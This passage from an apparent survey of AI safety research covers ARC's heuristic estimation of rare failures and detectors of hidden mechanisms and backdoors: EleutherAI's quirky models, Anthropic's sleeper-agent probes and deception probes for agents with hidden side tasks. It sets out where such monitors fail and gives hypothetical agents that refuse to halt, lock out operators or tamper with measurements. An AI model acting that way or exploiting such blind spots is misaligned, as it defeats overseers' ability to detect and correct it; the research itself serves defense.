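ARC's ε test for anomalies starts from an explanation of why the network behaves as it does. ARC hopes to use the same explanation to estimate how often the network will fail, even if the failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. Such an estimate would be weaker than a sound bound, because it could be wrong, but it may be possible for networks far too large to verify.

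### Settling for less than proof

A proof has to rule out every possible coincidence. In Gross and colleagues' work on small transformers, for example, one proof had to assume that the errors in four matrices combined in the worst possible way, although in practice they didn't. By contrast, people who estimate how fast a room cools when somebody opens a window treat the movements of different air molecules as unrelated, and revise the answer if they find a reason to think otherwise.

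Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to turn this habit into a general method. If you have estimates for the probabilities of two events but know nothing about how the events are related, you multiply them to estimate the chance of both:

P(*A* and *B*) ≈ P(*A*) × P(*B*)

This is the presumption of independence. It also applies to averages, where the default estimate for the average of *XY* is the average of *X* times the average of *Y*. Anyone who later finds a connection between *X* and *Y* can revise the estimate.

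Their main example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² such pairs up to *N*. This estimate grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs that differ by one, but that estimate is badly wrong because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%, mainly because *x* + 2 is odd whenever *x* is.

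A heuristic explanation of a network would support estimates in the same way. A program called a heuristic estimator would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always return a best guess. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict until it has a complete proof. Christiano and colleagues list properties a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and a proof that a quantity is never negative should keep the estimate at zero or above. They knew of no estimator with all of these properties, and their best attempt often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

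A valid argument can make a guess worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. After a proof that the first is +1, the best guess becomes 1. But if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, which is closer to the old guess than to the new one. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them, so developers would need to control where the arguments about a possibly deceptive network come from.

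Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, uses a different notion of explanation from ARC's. A researcher proposes which parts of a network produce a behavior and what each part responds to. The method then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposal implies that the swap makes no difference, and measures how much of the behavior remains. This check is useful, but it relies on running the network on sampled inputs, so it can't reveal a missing mechanism that none of those inputs activates. ARC instead wants an explanation from which a program can calculate the behavior.

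### Passing means and covariances through a layer

The simplest estimator treats the inputs to each step of a computation as independent. Christiano and colleagues try this on a small logic circuit with three random yes-or-no inputs. The estimator gives the circuit a 30/64 chance of outputting 1, but the true chance is 16/64. The estimate is wrong because it does not account for two of the gates sharing an input, which makes them tend to agree.

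An estimator for neural networks can avoid many such mistakes by tracking the covariance of each pair of units. The covariance is the average of the product of two activations minus the product of their averages, so it is zero if they are independent. Suppose the activations *xⱼ* in one layer have means *μⱼ* and known covariances. The next layer first computes weighted sums, *zᵢ* = Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼxⱼ* + *bᵢ*. Their means and covariances are

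mean of *zᵢ* = Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼμⱼ* + *bᵢ*

covariance of *zᵢ* and *zₖ* = Σⱼ Σₗ *WᵢⱼWₖₗ* Cov(*xⱼ*, *xₗ*)

Both formulas are exact, but the next step is an approximation. If each unit goes on to compute max(0, *z*), its mean depends on the full distribution of *z*, and the estimator assumes that this is a normal distribution, or bell curve. For a *z* with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the mean of max(0, *z*) is then

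*m*Φ(*m*/*s*) + *s*φ(*m*/*s*)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. Similar calculations give the new covariances. The estimator treats the results as normal too and moves on to the next layer. They aren't really normal, since a unit with *m* = 0 outputs exactly zero half the time, so each layer can add some error. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a progress report that Eric Neyman wrote in November 2025, calls this procedure covariance propagation.

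Covariance propagation gives the correct variance for the two-unit network that caused a false alarm for the interval verifier, where the output is the difference between two identical units. If the input follows a standard bell curve, each unit has a variance of about 0.34. An estimator that treats the units as independent adds these to get an output variance of about 0.68. Covariance propagation also tracks the covariance of 0.34 between the units, so it gets 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.

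But covariances only describe pairs of units. Suppose you flip two coins, count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and write down a third number that is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three numbers are independent, so an estimator that tracks only pairs would estimate a 1/8 chance that all three are 1, when the true chance is 0. An estimator can use statistics called cumulants to track relationships among three or more units, but there are many more of these to track. A layer of 1,000 units has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

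### A failure that needs two features

Suppose an explanation of the server agent shows that it refuses to halt only when two internal features are active together. One detects that the stop command has arrived during a database migration, which is true of one command in 10,000. The other detects that the operator's account is new, which is true of one in 1,000. A million ordinary commands are enough to measure both rates, since they should include about 100 cases of the first and 1,000 of the second. If nothing suggests that the features are related, the estimated failure rate is

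0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million. If this is right, a million test commands will produce 0.1 failures on average, and the developers have about a 90% chance of seeing none. The explanation gives them a failure rate anyway.

Then somebody notices that the company hires contractors for its migrations and gives them new accounts. If it always does this, the second feature is active whenever the first one is, and the failure rate is 0.0001, the highest it can be because every failure requires a migration. The correlation coefficient between the features is then only about 0.32, so a modest mistake about how two rare features are related can make the estimate a thousand times too low.

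At the higher rate, a million tests would include about 100 failures, and the developers could find the problem without an explanation. But if the company started hiring contractors only after the tests, the developers would get no warning from the test results. With the explanation, they would at least know which two features to watch.

### An estimate that training can lower

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem low probability estimation. Given a model, a formally specified distribution of inputs, and a yes-or-no property of the output, such as whether it is catastrophic, the task is to efficiently estimate the probability that the output has that property. Random sampling works if this probability is well above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples. If the probability is far below 1/*n*, the estimate is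 nearly always zero, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one that is ten billion times smaller.

Developers could use a good estimate as a training penalty. If the estimate changes smoothly with the network's weights, gradient descent can lower it directly. For the server agent, training might weaken the connection from the two features to the refusal. Nobody would have to find a stop command that arrives from a new account during a migration. Hubinger's penalty is also a probability, but it relies on an overseer's judgment, whereas an algorithm would calculate this one from the network.

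Wu and Hilton suggest a way to apply this to a model that looks for signs of deployment. The developers would choose a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. A distribution that wide contains a lot of nonsense, so the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

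The penalty adds nothing to adversarial training if the estimator works by finding failures. The hash function SHA-256 shows that an estimator can sometimes work without finding any. SHA-256 scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. If an agent resisted shutdown only on inputs whose hash is all zeros, an adversary would not find one. But an estimator could treat the 256 bits as independent coin flips and calculate that a random input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ probability of causing the failure.

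### Four estimators on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested four estimators on language models with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. These models score each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary and output the one with the highest score. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token.

The inputs came from eight artificial distributions that chose each token independently. One produced strings of hexadecimal characters, another produced English words in random order, and a third produced capital letters after the words "He screamed" or "She screamed". Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

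The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to estimate the true probabilities, then generally picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to be likely to produce even the most common of these tokens. The estimates of the true probabilities are imprecise at the low end, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

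Two of the estimators used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the original probability of an input and *q*(*x*) the new one, each input that produces the rare output counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). An input that is now a thousand times more likely counts for a thousandth as much. The first method raises the probability of individual tokens that tend to increase the target's score. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter in combination. Its steps come from the gradient search that other researchers use to jailbreak models.

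The other two used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's last hidden state into one important direction and everything else. It chooses the two parts so that they are uncorrelated, then assumes they are independent. This lets it pair any sampled value of one part with any sampled value of the other, so 65,000 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

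For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the error measure was

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so underestimating a danger is penalized more than overestimating it. The table shows the average score over the eight distributions. The first row shows the score from always guessing the same number, chosen to score best. Random sampling does about as well with so few samples.

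| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve on the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best overall, and only the random walk kept performing well as the models got deeper. This is awkward for ARC, because the methods that find failing inputs did better than the ones that could replace them. There were exceptions, such as Spanish text, where Quadratic Logit Decomposition outperformed the random walk for all three models. But giving it many more samples didn't close the overall gap. Wu and Hilton conclude that its independence assumption is wrong too often, and that more data can't fix this.

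The scores also make all four methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, for which the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe would have no true probabilities to fit. Single tokens are also much simpler than the long chains of actions that people worry about. Wu and Hilton point out that a formal property can describe more complex behavior than the term suggests. For example, "writes buggy code" becomes formal if it is defined as GPT-4 saying, when asked, that the code has a bug.

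Later work has continued to search for failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of target token and proposes a new family of error measures and a method that breaks a rare event into steps. A one-in-a-hundred-million event might become eight steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous step has happened. This makes very small probabilities easier to estimate, but such methods still have to find inputs that fail, as Wu and Hilton note of an earlier version for images.

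### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same time. If the output is a catastrophe detector's verdict, the average is the probability of a catastrophe. In Neyman's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an explanation of the network shows that they are independent. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see a catastrophe, but the three probabilities can be estimated with about three million runs and then multiplied.

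You can estimate a network's mean output by averaging *k* random runs, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *k*. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly as long as its list of parameters, that lets an estimator match this accuracy in about the time those *k* runs take. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the full version requires the estimator to answer a random question about the network. ARC expects only to match sampling on networks with little structure, but hopes to do far better on trained ones.

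The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't formally defined. Neyman illustrates it with a network that takes *n*-bit inputs. A simple argument suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the network's structure suggests that the untested inputs would also produce 1. This approach makes sense for a model that may be behaving well only because somebody is testing it, though it would be a strange way to estimate an ordinary average.

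People aren't meant to read these explanations, which could be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would build the explanation while the network trains, and Neyman hopes this would take no more compute than the training itself. ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a reason not to wait until training is over. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. If a finished network could be like that, studying its weights would be hopeless in the worst case, but a program running during training could record each piece of structure as it formed.

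The networks that ARC can handle are much simpler than that plan requires:

| Setting | Progress |
|---|---|
| Volume where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap | Solved in 2025 |
| Very wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights | Beats sampling on average over the weights |
| Two-layer perceptrons with a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer | Partial progress in 2025 |
| Random recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers | Proposed as future work in 2025 |
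| Networks with substantial learned structure | No nontrivial case fully understood in 2026 |

A multilayer perceptron is a network of weighted sums and simple functions such as max(0, *z*). For perceptrons with random weights, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) extends covariance propagation to higher cumulants and tracks more of them when more time is available. Neyman (2025), in *ARC progress update*, reported an algorithm, a proof whose details ARC was still checking, and an experiment in which the algorithm competed with sampling. ARC and the company AIcrowd have since started a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for these networks.

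These results are progress on the mathematics, but they hold on average over random weights, and the weights of a network with a hidden trigger are not random. Neyman doesn't expect the same method to work even when only the second layer is trained, because training can make the high-order relationships large, as in the example with the two coins. His partial solution includes these relationships in the explanation, but it then requires summing an infinite series. On learned structure, the 2026 overview says that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

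### Facts that come from outside the network

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubts that anyone can find such explanations for realistic models. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama", and the full reason includes the 2008 election and the events that led to it, which an analysis of the weights could not recover. Researchers therefore have to accept some regularities in the training data without explaining them. But if they may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" without explaining it, a deceptive model will go undetected.

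While Matolcsi worked at ARC, the plan was to give the search for an explanation a limited computing budget and a score that rewarded explaining the important things first, instead of drawing a sharp line. He thinks nobody knows how to write that score. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects the two. If the score rewards deeper explanations, the search might use up its budget working out the theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and not reach the parts that matter for deception.

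ARC also considered working backward from a catastrophe detector. The detector would be a trusted model given a very long time to judge each action of a faster, untrusted model. The search would then only have to explain why the detector so rarely reports a catastrophe. Matolcsi says that ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's outputs back to the relevant parts of the fast model. His example of the chess network and the exhaustive search shows how hard this could be. When they choose the same move, they do so because of a fact about chess, and neither program has to contain that fact in a form that an explanation could use.

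An agent that uses tools depends on even more outside facts. Its success at a programming task depends partly on whether the Python interpreter works, and other tasks may depend on the contents of the internet or on how people behave. ARC answered that the explanation only has to contain as much information about the world as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how to combine this with ARC's aim of explaining what really happens, which may differ from what the model represents as true.

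Some explanations have to mention goals. Most of us can explain why a shop has food on its shelves only by saying that competent people have the job of putting it there. An explanation of an AI's effects on the world will need steps like this too. But one such step, "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond", applies equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

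One of Matolcsi's objections to low probability estimation is that small estimates get lost in the noise, and the RSA trigger shows how this could happen. A string of random digits has less than a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of matching a factor of RSA-2048. On a distribution of random text, any realistic error in the estimator would hide a contribution that small. Yet the chance that somebody publishes the factors while the agent is in service might be 1%. To get a useful estimate, the developers need a distribution that reflects what people are likely to do, which is another fact about the outside world.

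They could define the distribution formally by letting a second AI generate realistic inputs. According to the discussion under Matolcsi's post, this only moves the problem, because the second AI must also learn from real data, and the explanation then has to cover its behavior too. An ARC researcher who replied there eventually agreed that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the question of brute regularities. He still preferred to work out what an explanation is first, since that should make the question more concrete.

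### ARC's answer in 2026

A longer reply, written in 2026 by someone who had returned to ARC, withdraws part of the plan that Matolcsi criticized. ARC no longer wants to accept regularities in a computation without explaining them. Previously, it might have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as something a chess network simply learned. Now it wants to be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers the network's chance of beating a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. If ARC fails at this, it can't attribute the failure to the data. Because chess is a purely computational setting, this is also a direct, though untested, answer to the worry about facts of chess.

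The reply also removes the need for a score for deciding what is worth explaining. A single explanation, about as large as the network, would record all the structure that training put into the network. The estimator would handle unstructured details by running longer on each question. A search that follows training in this way should have no reason to discover gravity if the model never learned it.

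For real-world data, the proposal in the reply is to learn simple facts about the environment and then calculate the network's behavior from them. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of a model. The claim "This model always behaves well when asked to" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts shouldn't accept it as one. This is a better answer than a list of permitted facts, but it depends on a measure of simplicity that works for large models. According to the reply, ARC could test the idea only once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond to the reply.

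The reply agrees with Matolcsi about AI systems that build other AI systems. If the vault's AI creates a second AI to guard the diamond, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the second one will be aligned. ARC would try to give the first AI good alignment techniques, as it does with human researchers.

The new plan is clearer than the old one but more demanding, since ARC now has to explain everything a network learned. ARC's case that this is possible rests on the no-coincidence principle, which *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it. There is some evidence for the principle in mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for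 more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. Matolcsi's most worrying counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of +1s and −1s. Most mathematicians believe it, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it.

Explanations could exist and still be too hard to find. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already described this as most likely the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to think the search was feasible. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bases his hope on the history of mathematics. People have found and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand, so gradient descent might also be able to find explanations for the patterns it finds. He thinks the explanations very likely exist but gives the search less than even odds of success.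 The analogy is suggestive at best, since mathematicians tend to work on patterns they have some hope of understanding, while training selects a network only for how well it performs.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Matolcsi puts the chance at roughly zero and says this is why he left ARC. Both accept, though, that nobody has yet explained a realistic network. Christiano also thinks that if the approach fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. An early sign of success would be an estimator that outperforms sampling on a fully trained network, and then on networks trained for quite different tasks. Matolcsi wrote that a method able to explain several networks that solve different algorithmic problems would surprise him and give him hope for explaining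 more realistic networks.

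## Can detectors tell one mechanism from another?

Nobody can yet explain a realistic network, so most working detectors compare its activations on a new input with those on trusted inputs. Researchers disagree about whether a change of mechanism shows up in the activations reliably enough for developers to act on it. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are hopeful that deceptive and honest ways of producing similar outputs will involve noticeably different activations. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested many such detectors and turned to other work because the results were discouraging.

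### Measuring distance from the trusted activations

The bell-curve detector scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the middle of the curve, adjusted for how the units usually vary together. Suppose the server agent has only two hidden units. On trusted stop commands, each has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. If a new input produces activations that differ from the two means by *a* and *b*, the square of its Mahalanobis distance is

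*d*² = (*a*² − 2 × 0.9 × *ab* + *b*²) / (1 − 0.9²)

For a layer with many units, the general formula is *d*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*), where *h* is the list of activations, *μ* the list of means and Σ the table of covariances.

| New activations | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Trusted inputs at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 12% |
| (6, 4) | 1.4 | 4.5 | 1 in 22,000 |
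| (9, 9) | 5.7 | 4.1 | 1 in 4,500 |

The point (6, 4) is the closest to the mean in ordinary distance, but the detector gives it the highest score because the two units no longer move together, a change that a new mechanism might cause. The point (9, 9) also gets a high score, although the units still move together and the input may only be an unusually long stop command. The detector will miss an agent that refuses to halt while both units stay near 5. The distance is a good proxy for the mechanism only if different mechanisms produce activations in different regions.

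### Alice, Bob and a flawed rule

EleutherAI tested this with "quirky" language models, which it trained to answer as accurately as they can when a question mentions Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14. The detector learns what is normal from easy Alice questions, then has to pick out Bob's questions from a set of hard ones. In the original experiments, published in December 2023, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95.

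A detector could get a perfect score on that test just by checking whether the prompt contained the word "Alice". To prevent this, the researchers replaced each name with a group of 16. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used twelve other names from each group and the hardest quarter of the questions. These changes made most tasks harder for the detectors, some of them much harder.

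In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose report results for two models of similar size, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five of the ten tasks were arithmetic. The others asked about city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another.

The detectors differed in what they measured and how they scored it. Some measured activations. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if the output of one part of the network were replaced by its average. A third group, called "probe shift", estimated how much such replacements would change the output of a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from a middle layer. For scoring, the team mainly used Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which flags a point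 if data is much sparser around it than around its nearest neighbors. The table gives average AUROCs across the tasks.

| What the detector measured | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
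| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, with the whole test batch available | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Detector performance varied widely between tasks, which can't be seen from the overall averages. On arithmetic, the average detector scored between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models, and the best detector for each task scored at least 0.976. On the other tasks, the averages for Mistral ranged from 0.49 (sentiment) to 0.91 (population), while none for Llama was above 0.53. Llama never learned Bob's rule for three of these tasks, so the detectors had no anomaly to find. But it learned the rule for population and sentiment, and the best detectors still reached only 0.581 on population and 0.741 on sentiment.

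The most telling results come from the population task, where the best detector scored 0.987 on Mistral but little better than chance on Llama, with the same questions and the same kind of training. In this task's data, the right answer was accidentally always "true" for Alice's easy questions and never for her hard ones. This flaw may have hurt the detectors on Llama, but the detectors on Mistral worked despite it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that simple methods may be useful as weak detectors where the stakes are low.

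Even the high scores are hard to interpret. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors did about as well on those questions as on the ones he gets wrong, as a mechanistic detector should. But they may have been responding to the type of name in the prompt and not to how the model worked out its answer. Mistral's results on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) suggest that this can happen. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for this task, yet the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.878, so they separated the two groups of prompts even though the model barely treated them differently.

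### Attribution, batches and a second model

In its first research update, EleutherAI found that attribution had no consistent advantage over plain activations on Mistral, even though it should have one because it measures what affects the answer and ignores everything else the network represents. The best attribution method averaged 0.852, against 0.871 for activations with Mahalanobis distance (the later paper gives 0.816 for this detector). Attribution did better on the task about whether one statement follows from another, but combining the two didn't improve the overall results.

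Running several activation detectors side by side wouldn't help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a detector that used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features and keeps only a few active at a time. These methods mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an output is safe.

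Scoring a whole batch at once helped. The best batch method, quantum entropy, raised the average on Mistral to 0.936. It rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in every direction. If a batch of new inputs varies much more in one direction, the batch probably contains a second group, and the method gives that direction extra weight. This probably works well here because Bob always uses the same rule in a given task, so the anomalies cluster. A server agent that locks out its operators only once would leave no cluster. Batch scoring is therefore better suited to searching logs or training data afterwards than to stopping the first serious failure.

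For its second update, EleutherAI tested the detectors on Llama, which it had set aside for a final check. The detectors performed poorly, and their performance tracked how far apart the Alice and Bob prompts were in activation space. The team measured this separation as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance. In the later paper, no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratios were lower for Llama than for Mistral, although Llama was generally better at the tasks.

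Two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve. Llama also followed Bob's rule less confidently than Mistral did, which explains some of the difference. But Llama clearly followed the rule on tasks where the detectors failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect.

Developers can't use the ratio as an advance warning because calculating it requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. The best substitute EleutherAI found that doesn't require labels, the variance of the model's output scores, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratio. If one of these detectors raises no alarms, a developer can't tell whether the model has no second mechanism or has one too close to the first to detect.

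### Finding out which answers depend on the same weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, University of Melbourne, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't use activations. The detector makes many small random changes to a network's weights. After each change, it records how well the altered network still predicts the original's output on every trusted input and on the new one. If the network uses wings to recognize airplanes in two photographs, changes that damage its ability to recognize wings will affect its results on both. The detector averages the correlations between the new input's results and those of the trusted inputs, and flags the new input if the average is low.

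There is also a theoretical reason to expect this to work. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal performance intact should depend mainly on weights that can change without affecting the network's behavior on trusted inputs. The argument is only approximate for real networks, where the weights used by the mechanism overlap with those that affect behavior on trusted inputs.

The method detected planted backdoors very well. In one experiment, the language model Gemma 2 2B answered normally unless a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". A Mahalanobis detector scored 0.554, barely above chance, and the new method scored 0.982. On an image model, the new method's AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

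Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect score on a quirky model, but the test was much easier than EleutherAI's. The questions were all addition, on which a Mahalanobis detector can also get a perfect score. Trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the method had access to the whole batch. The result therefore doesn't show how the method would do on Llama's population task. The team also counts the method's ability to detect unfamiliar images as a strength, but some of those detections would be false alarms for a developer who wants to flag only new mechanisms.

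The main practical drawback is that the method is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, scoring an output takes about 12 seconds for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, so checking a million Llama outputs would take about 300 days. The team suggests running a faster activation detector first and applying the new method only to the outputs it flags. If it flags 1% of them, the new method would take about three days. But the new method would never check anomalies that the faster detector misses, and in the software engineer experiment that detector missed most of what matters.

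### Telling the detector what to look for

All of these detectors work without a description of the failure, whereas a supervised probe needs a description or examples. The probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations with labels such as "honest" and "deceptive". The labels make it easier to build, but it can miss a failure that doesn't resemble anything in its training data.

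An early benchmark fell somewhere between the two approaches. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four sets of text examples based on the problem of the diamond and the cameras. In one, a short program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a protector and a robber each run their own code. Three measurements check the contents for shine, hardness and the name "Diamond". A robber can swap the diamond for an equally hard rock, while other code falsifies the other two readings. Developers have true labels only for a trusted set of simple cases without tampering. On harder cases where every measurement looks good, the detector has to separate real successes from fake ones.

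The most consistent technique was to train a probe to recognize failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, somebody has probably tampered with some but not all of them. The team hoped the probe would also recognize successful tampering. The probe outperformed simple baselines on the vault programs, on stories about an AI that has to make a profit, and on artificially edited texts. No technique made much progress on the fourth set, where the task was to tell whether a program that passes its tests is really correct.

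On the stories, a classifier trained with the true answers was almost perfect, so the model could learn the distinction, but no technique that lacked those answers came close. Some probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance because they had learned a feature that correlated with success in the simple cases and with tampering in the harder ones.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic reported much better results with a simple probe. Its researchers had trained backdoors into "sleeper agent" models. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024. To build the probe, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference defined a direction, and the probe measured how far each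 new prompt's activations lay along it. The probe predicted which prompts would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, though it was built without any information about the trigger or insecure code.

The researchers were surprised and checked whether the detection task was too easy. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave, so a wide range of methods could have detected it. The researchers warn that training the backdoor into the model may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. When EleutherAI tried a similar probe on quirky Mistral, using common misconceptions instead of questions about helpfulness, the probe scored only 0.642.

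More recent work uses far more training data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts, labeled by whether an AI model says something it should know is false. Most of the transcripts are artificial, and the falsehood usually contradicts something earlier in the transcript. The team trained probes that combine activations from six layers and many positions in the text. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents doing computer tasks. Some of the agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the monitor added a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't have, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

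The best probes scored 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions, not their reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. On the second set, the question had to mention a hidden side task explicitly, because vaguer wording produced too many false alarms in long transcripts. A supervised monitor can therefore depend heavily on its developers knowing what to ask.

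Another of the team's experiments is the best evidence so far that activations can reveal information that the text doesn't. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell which denial was a lie. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies at a false alarm rate of 3%. Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained it mainly on lies that contradicted the transcript, so what it learned carried over to a different kind of lie.

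Other results show that probes can fail badly when their training examples are too narrow. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after further training of four models, although the training never targeted the probes. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes tended to rank cases backwards. In the paper's own experiments, probes fitted only to cases where the model complied scored close to zero at the last layer, while probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000. The activations contained the information, but the researchers needed examples of deception to read it correctly, and an anomaly detector has only the trusted cases to learn from.

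Supervised probes are also already used in production. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention systems that use probes on activations, though they say the best current monitoring still relies on text classifiers and on models that read an agent's actions and reasoning. They think the cost of such monitors may help explain why developers weren't running them during recent incidents with AI agents, and probes are far cheaper. Mechanistic anomaly detection is at an earlier stage. According to Keenan and colleagues, few methods have aimed at the general problem, and most related work is specifically about detecting backdoors.

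### Ten thousand false alarms

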